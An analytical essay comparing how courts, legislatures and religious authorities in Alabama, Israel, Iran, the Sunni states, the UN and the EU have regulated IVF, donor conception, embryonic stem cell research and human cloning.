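Alabama elects its judges, and in 2018 its voters added support for "the sanctity of unborn life" to the state constitution. In February 2024, seven of the Alabama Supreme Court's nine justices agreed in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that the couples could sue. The majority opinion rests mainly on dictionaries and precedent. The court had held in 2011 that a fetus at any stage counts as a child under the 1872 law, and the clinic did not dispute this or deny that life begins at fertilisation. The clinic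 argued instead that an embryo is not a child if it is in a freezer rather than a womb, but the majority found no such exception in the text. The majority added that the 2018 amendment would support its reading if the wording were unclear.

The chief justice, Tom Parker, wrote separately and drew on Genesis, Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin. He concluded that nobody can wrongfully destroy human life without "incurring the wrath of a holy God". Commentators gave this opinion a lot of attention, but no other justice joined it, and according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Alabama Supreme Court Rules Frozen Embryos are “Unborn Children”*, such concurrences do not bind later courts. Religious voters had more influence through the amendment and the elections than Parker had through his theology.

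The couples' contracts were hard to reconcile with their claim. One couple had asked the clinic to destroy any embryo left frozen for more than five years, and another had agreed to give theirs to researchers who would destroy them. The court left it to the lower court to decide whether those agreements defeated the lawsuits.

Three large IVF providers stopped treatment because they feared similar lawsuits. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the legislature passed an immunity law, 81 to 12 in the House and 29 to 1 in the Senate (The 19th, 2024). Terri Collins, who steered it through the House, had sponsored the state's near-total ban on abortion in 2019. Republicans protected the clinics without settling whether a frozen embryo is a child (Chandler, 2024, *Alabama governor signs law protecting IVF providers*).

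The Alabama Code's *Civil and criminal immunity regarding in vitro fertilization* (2024) bars any lawsuit or prosecution for "the damage to or death of an embryo" against anyone providing or receiving IVF services. Read literally, it leaves patients whose clinic carelessly destroys their embryos with less protection than they had before the court called those embryos children. Makers of IVF supplies did not get full immunity, but they owe no more than the price of an IVF cycle, according to Sidley's *The Legal Environment for IVF and Other Assistive Reproductive Technology* (2024).

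The law did not apply to cases already in court, so the Mobile couples could continue their suits. In May 2024 the justices refused to rehear the case. Justice Will Sellers dissented, calling the ruling "a surprise, if not a shock, to our citizens". The last couple dropped their suit that December, so no jury set damages for the loss of the frozen embryos.

### Paying for IVF and calling embryos children

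The Alabama ruling made IVF a national issue in the 2024 election. In June the Southern Baptists passed their resolution on frozen embryos, and a day later Senate Republicans blocked a Democratic bill to create a national right to IVF. Most of them said they supported IVF but thought the bill went too far. Donald Trump promised during his campaign that the government or insurers would pay for treatment.

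His policy in office has been more modest. In February 2025 he ordered his advisers to propose ways of making IVF cheaper. In October he announced discounts on fertility drugs from one large manufacturer and guidance to help employers offer fertility cover separately from their main health insurance, though they don't have to offer it. The Catholic bishops objected to the promotion of IVF because it freezes and destroys embryos, but they welcomed support for treatments that address the causes of infertility. Neither the bishops nor the Southern Baptists stopped the policy, and both churches include many members who have used IVF or approve of it.

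Opponents of embryo destruction have had more success with a small grant programme. Since 2002 Congress has paid for campaigns encouraging couples to donate surplus embryos to other couples, which supporters call embryo adoption. *Trump Admin Moves to Protect Frozen Embryos From Destruction* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the health department revised the programme in June 2026 to treat frozen embryos as human children. Raw Story's *Trump admin's quiet change to obscure grant exposed a chilling long-term plan* (2026) reports that advocates of reproductive rights see the change as a sign of something much larger. For now the change applies to one grant and gives embryos no legal rights, but officials could cite its wording elsewhere.

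### Stem cell funding in 2026

Obama's order still governs grants for embryonic stem cell research, but NIH (2026) announced in January that it would stop approving new cell lines while it reviewed whether scientists still need them. Researchers may keep using the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. They still cannot use federal money to obtain cells from embryos. NIH also no longer supports research on fetal tissue from elective abortions.

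NIH gave scientific reasons for the pause. It had approved no new line since December 2023, and its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off in 2019. Spending on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells without using an embryo, was rising. The groups that welcomed the pause gave moral reasons. In *Public Comment*, written for the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, Louttit (2026) urged NIH to stop funding the research altogether and spend the money on work that does not put Americans "in moral conflict". Supporters of the Hyde Amendment made the same argument fifty years earlier. Four Catholic organisations led by the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) also sent comments.

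Scientists have asked NIH to resume approvals. The Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research warned the pause could disrupt clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases. The University of California's *UC Response to NIH Pause on New Submissions* makes the stronger point that embryonic cells are the benchmark for judging the alternatives, because researchers have to compare a reprogrammed cell with an embryonic one to know whether it behaves the same way. But they can use the existing lines for many of these comparisons, so this is a better argument against ending the funding than against the pause.

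The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, has called the pause temporary, but the January notice set no end date. Even if NIH stopped funding all research on embryonic stem cells, a laboratory in California could still use state or private money to take embryos apart and grow new stem cell lines.

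## Israel, Iran and Sunni states: rules approved by religious jurists

Religious jurists, scholars who rule on what religious law allows, have more official power in Israel and Iran than bishops do anywhere in western Europe. Rabbinical courts control the marriages of Israel's Jewish citizens, and Iran's head of state is a Shia cleric. Yet scientists in both countries take surplus IVF embryos apart for stem cells, which is a crime in Germany. Jurists in Israel, Iran and the Sunni states have generally cared less about what happens to a five-day-old embryo than about who its parents are.

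### When an embryo counts in Jewish and Islamic law

The Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, describes an embryo as "mere water" until the fortieth day. This referred to embryos in the womb, since nobody could then keep one anywhere else. Most modern rabbis who considered embryos in a dish concluded that these have an even weaker claim to protection, because they cannot become children unless somebody transfers them to a womb.

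The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission collected several such opinions in *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research* (2000). Elliot Dorff, a Conservative rabbi, argued that an embryo outside the womb has no legal status in Jewish law. Moshe Tendler, an Orthodox rabbi and biologist, compared destroying one to wasting sperm, which Jewish law forbids without good reason. Under his comparison, scientists would still have to justify destroying embryos, but the act would be far less serious than homicide. Some medieval authorities gave the early embryo more weight and let Jews break the Sabbath to save one younger than forty days, which is hard to explain if the embryo is only water at that stage.

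Jewish law obliges people to heal the sick and men to have children, and both duties count in favour of the new techniques. According to *Honeymoon, medical treatment or big business?*, a study of German and Israeli newspapers, Jewish law also lets a man divorce his wife if they have had no children in ten years. An Orthodox rabbi who forbade IVF would therefore leave some couples unable to fulfil a commandment and some wives at risk of divorce.

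Islamic jurists ask when the soul enters the body. A saying of the Prophet Muhammad describes three stages in the womb, after which an angel breathes in the soul. Most scholars count each stage as forty days, which puts ensoulment at 120 days, while others rely on a different saying and put it at about forty. *Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Bioethics in the Islamic Context* (Saniei and Kargar, 2021) concludes that destroying an early embryo in research is therefore not murder in Islamic law. Many jurists still forbid abortion well before ensoulment unless there is a serious reason. But research under the 14-day rule ends long before either date given for ensoulment.

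Lineage matters far more than the embryo's fate, because in Islamic law it determines whom a child inherits from and may marry. A jurist who accepts the loss of a surplus embryo may still strongly object to the use of donor sperm.

### Israel: free IVF and careful records of parentage

Israel pays for more IVF than any comparable country. *Too much equity*, an article on Israeli egg freezing, reports that any Israeli woman up to the age of 45 can have almost unlimited free treatment until she has two children with her current partner. Israeli women undergo about five times as many treatment cycles per head as women in the European Union and twelve times as many as Americans. Israeli clinics carried out 20,886 cycles in 2002, compared with 4,680 in Austria, which had a larger population, according to *Patterns of globalized reproduction*. Between 33 and 42 per cent of Israeli patients are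 in their forties, when few treatments succeed, and some Israeli scholars doubt that it is ethical to offer these women so much treatment.

Religion is only one reason for this generosity. *Exploring the experiences of English-speaking women who have moved to Israel* lists the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply" alongside the trauma of the Holocaust and the wish to maintain the country's Jewish population. The funding rules also do not follow religious law on marriage. Israel's rabbinical courts will not marry two women, but the public health system will pay for either to have IVF.

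The rabbis also influence the rules about parentage. If a married Jewish woman has a child by another Jewish man, the child may be a *mamzer*, a status that prevents marriage to most other Jews. A laboratory mix-up could leave a child unable to marry in Israel, where Jews have no civil marriage. *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction* describes how Orthodox couples can ask for a religious supervisor to watch laboratory staff handle their eggs and sperm. Some rabbis who permit donor sperm prefer a non-Jewish donor, because his child with a married Jewish woman is not a *mamzer*.

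Israel's parliament, the Knesset, built similar concerns into its statutes. The 1996 surrogacy law normally requires a surrogate to be unmarried and to share the intended mother's religion. *Balancing choice and socioeconomic realities* notes that egg donation has its own law, while health ministry directives govern most other techniques. The egg donation law set up a register that helps prevent children of the same donor from marrying each other.

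### Israeli stem cells, and who oversees the work

Israel has no statute on embryo research. *The Israeli Approach to Cloning and Embryonic Research* (Ben-Or, 2000) reported that a government committee had recommended a 14-day limit in 1994, but the limit had not become law. Regulations from 1987 allowed doctors to collect eggs only for treatment. Some scientists believed the law forbade all embryo research and avoided it, while others did a little. Ben-Or, a lawyer in the justice ministry, thought it wrong to leave such a sensitive matter to the researchers' own interpretation.

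Israeli researchers nevertheless played a large part in the first work on embryonic stem cells. Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor, a fertility doctor in Haifa, co-authored James Thomson's 1998 paper on the first human lines. In 2001 German legislators were debating whether to allow imports of embryonic stem cells, and the cells that Oliver Brüstle wanted to bring into Germany came from Haifa. That August *The Use of Embryonic Stem Cells for Therapeutic Research* (2001), a report by an advisory committee of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, supported taking stem cells from surplus IVF embryos.

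Observers disagree about how strictly Israel supervises this work. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative journalism organisation, described lax regulation in which a few researchers on closed committees made decisions and the health ministry published no reports on the controversial techniques it approved. hPSCreg, a European registry of stem cell lines, calls Israeli oversight very tight and says scientists may use only surplus embryos, under guidelines that include the 14-day rule. Both descriptions could be accurate if the committees are strict about permits but tell the public little. Guidelines are also easier to change than a statute and harder for an outsider to enforce.

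The sociologist Barbara Prainsack has warned against relying on Jewish law to explain Israel's permissiveness. "Religion alone tends to explain too much, and therefore it explains too little," she wrote, in a passage quoted by *I6 passages*, a study of a stem cell line that went from Israel to France. Secular Israelis are as permissive about embryo research and cloning as religious ones. *I6 passages* also points to the country's demographic ambitions and its biotechnology industry, which benefits from the tens of thousands of spare embryos in Israeli freezers. The rabbis could have obstructed the research and had no reason to, but it doesn't follow that they caused it.

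### A cloning ban with an expiry date

The birth of Dolly the sheep led members of the Knesset to submit three bills on cloning and genetic experiments in March 1997. Most of the scientists and doctors who testified opposed any law. The committee drafting a law also met at the offices of Israel's two Chief Rabbis, because the Knesset customarily asks for the position of Jewish law on bills that touch it. According to Ben-Or, the rabbis had no objection to genetic science and stressed the duty to do the utmost to heal. But they objected to cloning because they feared it could lead people to sort human beings into superior and inferior, recalling "those darkest days in human history", and not because of the destruction of embryos.

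Unlike German legislators, the Knesset did not respond to the Nazi past with an absolute principle of dignity. In November 1997, a UNESCO declaration stated that reproductive cloning violates human dignity, over the objections of Israel's delegate and some others. Israel's law of January 1999 banned reproductive cloning for five years so that the country could examine whether it violates human dignity. The law also banned inheritable genetic changes, though the health minister can permit some if an advisory committee recommends it.

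The Knesset has renewed the ban several times. The first five years ended in January 2004, but the renewal did not appear in the official law book until 31 March, so the ban may have lapsed for almost three months. In 2009 the government asked for five more years and the committee chose seven. Meir Sheetrit, speaking for the committee, said scientists had persuaded members that a permanent law would also scare researchers away from legitimate work (The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-cloning law renewed for 7 years*). In 2016 the committee's chairman, Uri Maklev of an ultra-Orthodox party, steered through another temporary ban that left room for research. It passed by 31 votes to 2 (The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*).

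The Israeli government's bill to amend the cloning law (February 2024) proposed extending the ban to 31 May 2029 and widening it to cover embryos made from genetically altered cells other than eggs and sperm. The government's notes call such embryos a theoretical possibility for now. In the notes, the government also argues that expiry dates force legislators to review the science every few years. If they don't renew the ban in time, it lapses, whereas a French ban stays in force even if Parliament is late with its scheduled review.

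Israel's cloning law is unclear about whether research cloning is allowed. Legislators defined cloning by its result so that nobody could escape the ban by inventing a new method, a problem that reached Britain's highest court in 2003. The original text forbade creating "a complete human being" identical to another, and Ben-Or read it as allowing research cloning. The amended text of the Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) counts the creation of a genetically identical *embryo* as reproductive cloning and raises the maximum prison term from two years to four. Taken literally, this also forbids research cloning, but the law's stated purpose is only to prevent reproductive cloning, and the notes to the 2024 bill describe therapeutic cloning as research worth protecting.

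### Sunni states: IVF for husband and wife

Scholars at Al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, approved IVF in a 1980 fatwa, several years before Egypt had an IVF clinic. A fatwa is a jurist's answer to a question about religious law. It binds courts only if the state says so, but many believers and doctors follow it. In 1984 a council of jurists in Mecca took a similar position, and *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction* describes national rules that followed the fatwas. These jurists didn't share the Vatican's objection to separating conception from sex. Islam treats infertility as an illness and teaches Muslims to seek a cure for illness.

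Sunni jurists allowed IVF only if nobody outside the marriage took part. The egg must come from the wife and the sperm from her husband, and the embryo must be returned to her while the marriage lasts. She may not use his sperm after a divorce or his death. Saniei and Kargar explain that the jurists reached the ban on donors by analogy, a recognised method for questions that scripture does not address. They reasoned that donor sperm, like adultery, brings another man's seed into a marriage and confuses the child's lineage, so the same prohibition applies.

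The jurists applied this reasoning even inside a polygamous household. The Mecca council at first let one wife carry an embryo made from another wife's egg. It withdrew the permission in 1985 because the woman carrying the embryo might also conceive naturally, making it unclear which wife was the child's mother.

At its seventeenth session, the same body allowed scientists to take stem cells from surplus fertilised eggs if the source was legitimate and the couple consented. This was roughly the position in the bills that the US Congress passed twice and George W. Bush vetoed both times.

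In Egypt, doctors may treat only married couples, using the couple's own eggs and sperm, and may not arrange donation or surrogacy, according to *In the Arab Bedroom*, an interview about sexual life in the region. The rule comes largely from professional regulation, including an ethics code for doctors that the health minister issued in 2003. Saudi Arabia wrote similar conditions into a royal decree on fertility clinics.

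Turkey has almost the same rule without relying on fatwas. The republic is constitutionally secular, although a government department employs the country's imams. Health ministry regulations have limited IVF to married couples using their own eggs and sperm since 1987. In 2010 the ministry also forbade Turks to seek donors abroad, invoking a section of the criminal code that punishes people for concealing a child's lineage. Turkey's ban is one of the strictest, so such bans can hardly require a formal role for religious jurists. Shared ideas about family may matter more than the legal relationship between religion and state.

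### Iran: one country, many fatwas

Iranian doctors have offered IVF since 1988. Shia Islam has no equivalent of the pope. Believers choose a senior scholar to follow, usually a Grand Ayatollah, and the scholars often disagree. In 1999 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, issued a fatwa allowing donor eggs and donor sperm. He reasoned that adultery requires sexual intercourse, which donor conception does not involve. Moshe Feinstein, the most influential Orthodox rabbi in postwar America, had argued much the same when he ruled that a child conceived with donor sperm is not a *mamzer*.

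The Sunni ban on donation depends on an analogy that extends adultery to a case without sex, while Khamenei's permission takes the definition of adultery literally. Writers often contrast Shia jurists, who reason independently, with Sunni jurists, who keep to scripture, but that contrast is misleading on donation. The Shia method mattered because it let one scholar disagree with the rest and still attract followers.

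Many jurists disagreed. The Lebanese ayatollah Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah accepted donor eggs but not donor sperm. Ali al-Sistani in Iraq advises caution and considers most donation unacceptable. Grand Ayatollah Shobairi Zanjani, answering a reader in Shafaqna's *Donating eggs to infertility clinics*, ruled that the sperm and egg must come from a married couple, but that the marriage can be temporary. Shia law recognises marriages for a fixed period, and a man may have more than one wife, so he can marry an egg donor for a few days. His wife cannot marry a sperm donor because she already has a husband. This is one reason donor sperm is much more controversial in Iran than donor eggs.

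The legal scholar Nadjma Yassari writes in The Immanent Frame's *Privatization of assisted reproductive technologies in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) that, from the early 1990s, clinics hung fatwas in their reception halls so that patients could see which cleric had approved which procedure. Iranian judges may also rely on the fatwas of recognised jurists where no statute covers the matter. By about 2000, more than fifty fertility centres had opened, with almost no legislation in place. Fatwas served some of the purposes of a licence, but they involved no inspection, and a clinic could choose the jurist who suited it.

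### The embryo donation law of 2003

Parliament then passed a law on the least controversial kind of donation. The 2003 Act, which has only five articles, lets a married couple give an embryo to another married couple who cannot have children. Because the sperm and egg come from a husband and wife, even jurists who reject sperm donation could accept it. The Guardian Council, which checks every bill against Islamic law, approved the Act. Behjati Ardakani, Karoubi and colleagues (2015), most of whom work at an Iranian fertility research institute, list the conditions for receiving an embryo, which include Iranian citizenship, good health, no drug addiction and a court's finding that the couple are morally fit.

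The Act doesn't say who the child's parents are. Yassari reports that most of the Grand Ayatollahs the drafters consulted thought the child belonged to the people who supplied the egg and sperm. Parliament therefore required the receiving couple to care for, educate and financially support the child, but did not make them its legal parents. The child does not inherit from the couple. Strictly, the child should inherit from the donors, but this right is of little use because the child cannot learn who they are. Clinics must protect donors' names as they would state secrets, and unlawful disclosure can bring up to ten years in prison.

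Khamenei's ruling has the same gap. It permits donor sperm but says the mother's husband is not the child's father, according to Iran International's *Egg And Sperm Donation Requires Fatwa, Deems Minister*. Even the most permissive of these jurists would not accept that a laboratory procedure can change a child's lineage.

Many families work around the problem by registering the child as their own, which Yassari says is common, or by asking a brother or sister to donate. A lawyer interviewed for *Challenges of Egg, Sperm, and Embryo Donation* (Saeedinia, Shahbazi Sighaldeh and colleagues, 2025) said that the court's permission gives the child a third of each spouse's property by will. Islamic law normally lets people leave no more than a third of their property outside the heirs' fixed shares.

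Iranian judges have applied the Embryo Donation Act unevenly. *An Evaluation of Iranian Judges' Decisions about The Act of Embryo Donation* (Milanifar, Behjati Ardekani and Akhondi, 2015) examined 80 rulings from 2006 to 2011. The Act asks for a valid medical certificate of infertility. In 73 cases the file included a certificate from the state's forensic medicine service, which the Act does not mention. Some courts presumed the couple's moral fitness, others heard witnesses, and 14 made local inquiries, which can reveal the treatment to neighbours from whom the couple are hiding it. All 80 couples were patients of one Tehran clinic, so the study cannot show how often judges refuse.

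In 70 of the 80 cases, the husband was infertile. Milanifar and colleagues suggest this is because a man with an infertile wife can marry again, while a woman with an infertile husband cannot take a second husband. Another likely reason is that a couple who need only an egg can use a donor under a fatwa, without going to court. Couples who need sperm can lawfully use embryo donation instead of sperm donation, which most jurists reject.

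### Iranian stem cells and unsupervised clinics

The Iranian state has been more active in research than in fertility treatment. Khamenei approved research on embryonic stem cells in 2002, and a year later the Royan Institute in Tehran, part of a state-backed academic organisation, announced the country's first line of these cells. Royan has been more cautious about donors, and Saeedinia and colleagues report that it now refuses sperm donation.

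Egg and sperm donation remain outside the statute. Clinics had relied on fatwas for decades by 2023, when a deputy health minister said that donation required one. He was largely describing existing practice, though Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, presented his statement as a blow to infertile couples. The head of an association of midwives described the position more exactly, saying that sperm donation in Iran was neither legal nor illegal.

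In October 2024, Saeedinia and colleagues brought together twelve Iranian specialists, including doctors, geneticists, a judge and a religious scholar, for a discussion of about four hours. They described brokers who sell eggs and sperm, clinics that live off donation and sex selection, and an 18-year-old who died from the effects of egg-donation drugs. Nobody keeps a national register, so one man can father an unknown number of children who might later marry one another. As a result, a rule meant to protect lineage has led to the birth of children whose lineage nobody can trace. Twelve invited experts cannot establish how common these problems are, but several of them work in the system.

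One participant wanted to refer the whole question to the supreme leader. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that Khamenei died in an air strike on 28 February 2026, and that his son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later but had still not appeared in public by July. Shia jurists generally tell believers to choose a living scholar to follow, though those who already follow a scholar may often continue after his death. Khamenei's ruling may therefore carry less weight with new patients as time passes. If clinics can no longer rely on it, they can turn to other ayatollahs, but no act of parliament supports egg or sperm donation.

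### Strict about parents, permissive about embryos

These countries do not fit on a single scale from strict to liberal. Egypt is stricter than Britain about who may have IVF, but the Sunni jurists whose rulings shaped its rules are more permissive than German legislators about surplus embryos. The Vatican and the Sunni councils both reject donors and surrogates, but only the Vatican rejects IVF itself. Italy's 2004 law originally placed restrictions on parents much like Egypt's, but it also protected the embryo in ways that Sunni jurists did not require.

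Governments do not always do what religious jurists ask. Bolzonar's *Common Anthropological Concerns and Different Answers* compares surrogacy policy with Catholic, Muslim and Jewish teaching and finds that governments followed that teaching only partly. Israel, for example, allows surrogacy although many Orthodox rabbis dislike it.

Written rules are also a poor guide to what patients do. Most Iranian clinics are private, and a clinic that breaks a rule on donors has reason to keep quiet, as do its patients. Sunni couples have travelled to Lebanon and Iran for donor eggs that they cannot get at home, and Turkish couples go to Northern Cyprus despite the 2010 ban. If a woman comes home pregnant, the authorities would have to test the child's DNA to prove that she used a donor.

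## Why the United Nations could not agree a ban on cloning

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a permanent observer at the United Nations, so its diplomats can address delegates and circulate papers but cannot vote. Between 2001 and 2005 they pressed for a treaty against all human cloning. The talks produced no treaty, even though almost every government already wanted to outlaw the cloning of babies.

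### A narrow proposal and a broad one

In August 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori claimed to have 700 couples ready to take part in a cloning experiment. That year France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to leave research cloning for later, although both already banned it at home. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they thought a ban on both kinds could never win the near-unanimity a UN treaty needs. The Center is an American group that campaigns for controls on genetic technology.

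The U.S. government (2004) wanted "to ban all forms of human cloning", and the Holy See (2002) had told a UN committee that the distinction between the two kinds of cloning was unacceptable. By autumn 2002 about forty countries agreed with them, enough to prevent consensus, and the UN postponed the question for a year. In *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, Arsanjani (2006), who worked in the UN's legal office, lists ten countries that sponsored the Franco-German plan and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda.

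Delegates considered two drafts in 2003. Costa Rica's called for a treaty against all human cloning, and more than forty countries sponsored it. Belgium's called for a ban on reproductive cloning only, but required states to control research cloning by a ban, a moratorium or legislation. Britain, China, Japan and Sweden were among the Belgian draft's sponsors.

Early in 2003 the Bundestag told the German government to change its position. Deputies from the Greens and the Christian Democrats, along with many Social Democrats, thought the narrow treaty would appear to approve research that was a crime in Germany.

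### A majority of one

On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the UN's legal committee to postpone the cloning question for two years. Its delegate said the Islamic states were not taking sides and wanted time to find a consensus. Belgium supported the motion. Uganda belonged to the Islamic Conference but had sponsored the total ban. Its delegate opposed the motion, saying the problem could not wait.

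The motion to postpone passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists every country's vote. Germany, France, Britain, China, India and nearly all the large Muslim states voted for postponement. Italy, Spain, Ireland and the United States voted against, as did Israel, whose scientists were taking embryos apart to obtain stem cells.

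One changed vote would have defeated the motion, but probably would not have produced an effective treaty. Treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and Britain and China had no intention of ratifying a total ban. In December Costa Rica tried to get the full General Assembly to vote on its draft. According to Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two*, Costa Rica and the United States settled for cutting the delay to one year, apparently because they lacked the votes.

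Support for the total ban then weakened a little. Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew as sponsors, and so did Spain after the Socialists won the 2004 election. In November 2004 neither side was sure of a majority, so Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty.

### The declaration of 2005

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The text asks states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. If "inasmuch as" means "because", the text asks for a ban on all human cloning, but if it means "to the extent that", the ban covers only the kinds that are incompatible with these principles, and each government can decide which those are.

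Governments read the declaration either as a ban on all human cloning or as a text that still allowed cloning for research. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises the committee's debate in February. The American delegate said the world had called for a ban on all human cloning. The Russian delegate also voted in favour, but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning. The British delegate could not support a text that might be read as a total ban, and said British scientists would continue their work under licence. Singapore's delegate complained that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" a shared concern about cloned babies. Belgium tried to replace one of the main paragraphs and lost by three votes, 52 to 55.

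Countries' votes were a poor guide to their own laws. France, Canada and Norway banned research cloning at home but voted against the declaration. The United States voted for it but had no national ban of its own, because the Senate would not pass one. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration, and Canada's thought the negotiators had strayed into reproductive rights.

The votes did not divide neatly along religious lines. The Islamic Conference abstained as a bloc in February, but in March Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Morocco voted in favour while Iran, Egypt and Indonesia abstained. Arsanjani thinks the bloc's insistence on consensus was a safe strategy, since some members had close ties to powerful states on each side.

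### Why nobody gave way

Robert George, a Princeton bioethicist who advised the American mission, called the dispute "a game of chicken" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning*. In that game two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

Everyone at the negotiations wanted to stop reproductive cloning. But judging by their statements, the United States and the Holy See preferred no treaty to one that banned only reproductive cloning, while Britain and Belgium preferred no treaty to one that banned all human cloning, so neither side would give way.

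Both sides also had reasons to wait. An American official argued that a stronger agreement later was better than an imperfect one immediately, and supporters of research could hope that the 2004 presidential election would change American policy. Bush won the election, and countries never reached the stronger agreement.

Some delegates suggested a compromise that might have worked, a treaty against cloning "human beings" that let each country define the term. Germany could then have included embryos and Britain could have left them out. Arsanjani reports that supporters of a total ban refused. The Holy See argued that "the world cannot take two different roads." If a cloned embryo is a human being, it is one in every country, and accepting a treaty that allowed either answer would have meant conceding that the question was a matter of opinion.

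### The case for refusing half a ban

Those who refused the partial ban thought it would be worse than no ban, because a law that let scientists clone embryos but forbade anyone to put one in a womb would require the embryos to die. Carolyn Willson, the American mission's legal adviser, called this "a morally abhorrent prospect". In its 2004 leaflet, the US government wrote that a partial ban "would essentially authorize" making embryos in order to kill them. The Holy See added that all cloning is reproductive, because it produces a human embryo whatever the scientist intends.

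Delegates also raised practical concerns. *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, by the Catholic campaign group C-Fam, reports that Italy's delegate said that once laboratories held large numbers of cloned embryos, nobody could make sure that none reached a womb. An American official asked what the authorities would do after a woman became pregnant with a clone, and whether enforcement would mean forced abortion. Nigeria's delegate feared that poor women would supply the eggs. Britain replied that it had set up a stem cell bank so that researchers could share a small number of cell lines and would not need an endless supply of eggs.

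The objection that a treaty would permit research cloning is stronger against Belgium's draft than against the Franco-German proposal. The Franco-German proposal did not address research cloning, and a treaty does not authorise an act by leaving it out. In 1963, for example, the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water without endorsing underground tests, which they continued to hold. Belgium's draft listed regulation as an acceptable way to deal with research cloning, and opponents could reasonably call that approval.

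Supporters of a total ban also had a tactical reason to oppose a first treaty that banned only cloned babies. An editorial in The New Atlantis, an American journal that favoured a total ban, called the promise of a second treaty a "transparent ploy", arguing that it would never get enough support once the first was signed. That prediction was probably right, because the two sides agreed only on stopping cloned babies, and that shared aim was the total-ban side's only leverage.

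Refusing a partial treaty made little practical difference to the countries that wanted a total ban. Scientists in Britain and elsewhere could still clone embryos for research, as they could have under a partial treaty. The world was left without a binding ban on cloning babies, but so far no cloned baby is known to have been born.

### What Europe managed

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, had already made the compromise that the UN rejected. Its biomedicine convention, opened for signature in Oviedo in April 1997, requires states that allow embryo research to give the embryo "adequate protection", and forbids creating embryos for research. In January 1998 the Council added a protocol against creating a human being "genetically identical to another human being". Its explanatory report leaves each country's law to define "human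 being", and the Netherlands declared that the term meant only someone who has been born.

Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day. By November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), 24 had ratified it and 31 had ratified the convention.

Britain and Germany have signed neither the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine nor the accompanying ban on cloning. In January 1998 the British government said it agreed with the cloning ban but was still consulting on the convention, The Independent reported. The convention's ban on making embryos for research also conflicts with British law. German critics thought the convention too weak, partly because it allows some research on people who cannot give consent, according to DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*. Italy has signed both agreements but ratified neither,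 and the Holy See, which is entitled to join, has signed neither.

The protocol therefore applies mostly to countries that had no wish to clone humans. It is still a binding ban in two dozen states, which is more than the UN achieved, and it exists because the drafters let governments disagree about embryos.

### Paying for stem cells, and patenting them

The European Union could not avoid the question in the same way, because its members pay into a single research budget. Research that some members wanted the budget to fund was a crime in others. Mondo and Close (2018), in *Morality politics in the European parliament*, trace the solution to Philippe Busquin, a Belgian Socialist who was the EU's research commissioner. Under its 2002–2006 research programme, the EU would not pay for destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, but it could pay for later work on the cells in countries where that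 was legal. American officials had made almost the same distinction in 1999.

Opponents in the European Parliament included conservatives and some Greens. In 2006 the lower house of Poland's parliament declared such research contrary to Polish law, but the EU's science ministers kept the rule for the next programme, and it remained in the one that ran to 2020.

Mondo and Close interviewed thirteen current and former members of the European Parliament and a representative of a Christian party. Most thought nationality was the best predictor of votes on such issues, and attributed the conservatism of some delegations to the strength of Christianity in their home countries. Busquin and one other interviewee thought the funding deal might have failed if the largely Catholic countries of central Europe had joined the EU before the vote. The sample is small and over-represents Belgian Socialists,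 and Busquin was assessing his own compromise.

Oliver Brüstle, the German scientist who had wanted to import cells from Haifa, held a patent on nerve-cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells. Greenpeace, an environmental group with no religious affiliation, challenged it. EU law forbids patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". On 18 October 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that this covered any invention that depended on destroying embryos, even if someone else had destroyed them long before. The court also counted a cloned egg as an embryo.

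The EU could fund research on cells whose use the scientist could not patent, because its funding rule treats the destruction of the embryo as a separate act, while its patent ruling treats it as part of the invention. Scientists could still do the research, but the ruling made it less attractive to investors.

### Why there are no known clones

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, though one could exist without anyone knowing, since it would look like a much younger twin of one adult. Antinori produced none, and neither did his colleague Panos Zavos, who told the US Congress in 2002 that work was ready to begin. The Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, also produced none, although their company announced a cloned baby that December.

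National bans explain part of this. They carry long prison sentences, up to twelve years in Slovakia and thirty in France, and few fertility doctors would risk their licence for one patient. But the United States has no federal law against cloning a baby, and neither do many of its states. If bans were the main obstacle, the first clone should have appeared in a country without a ban.

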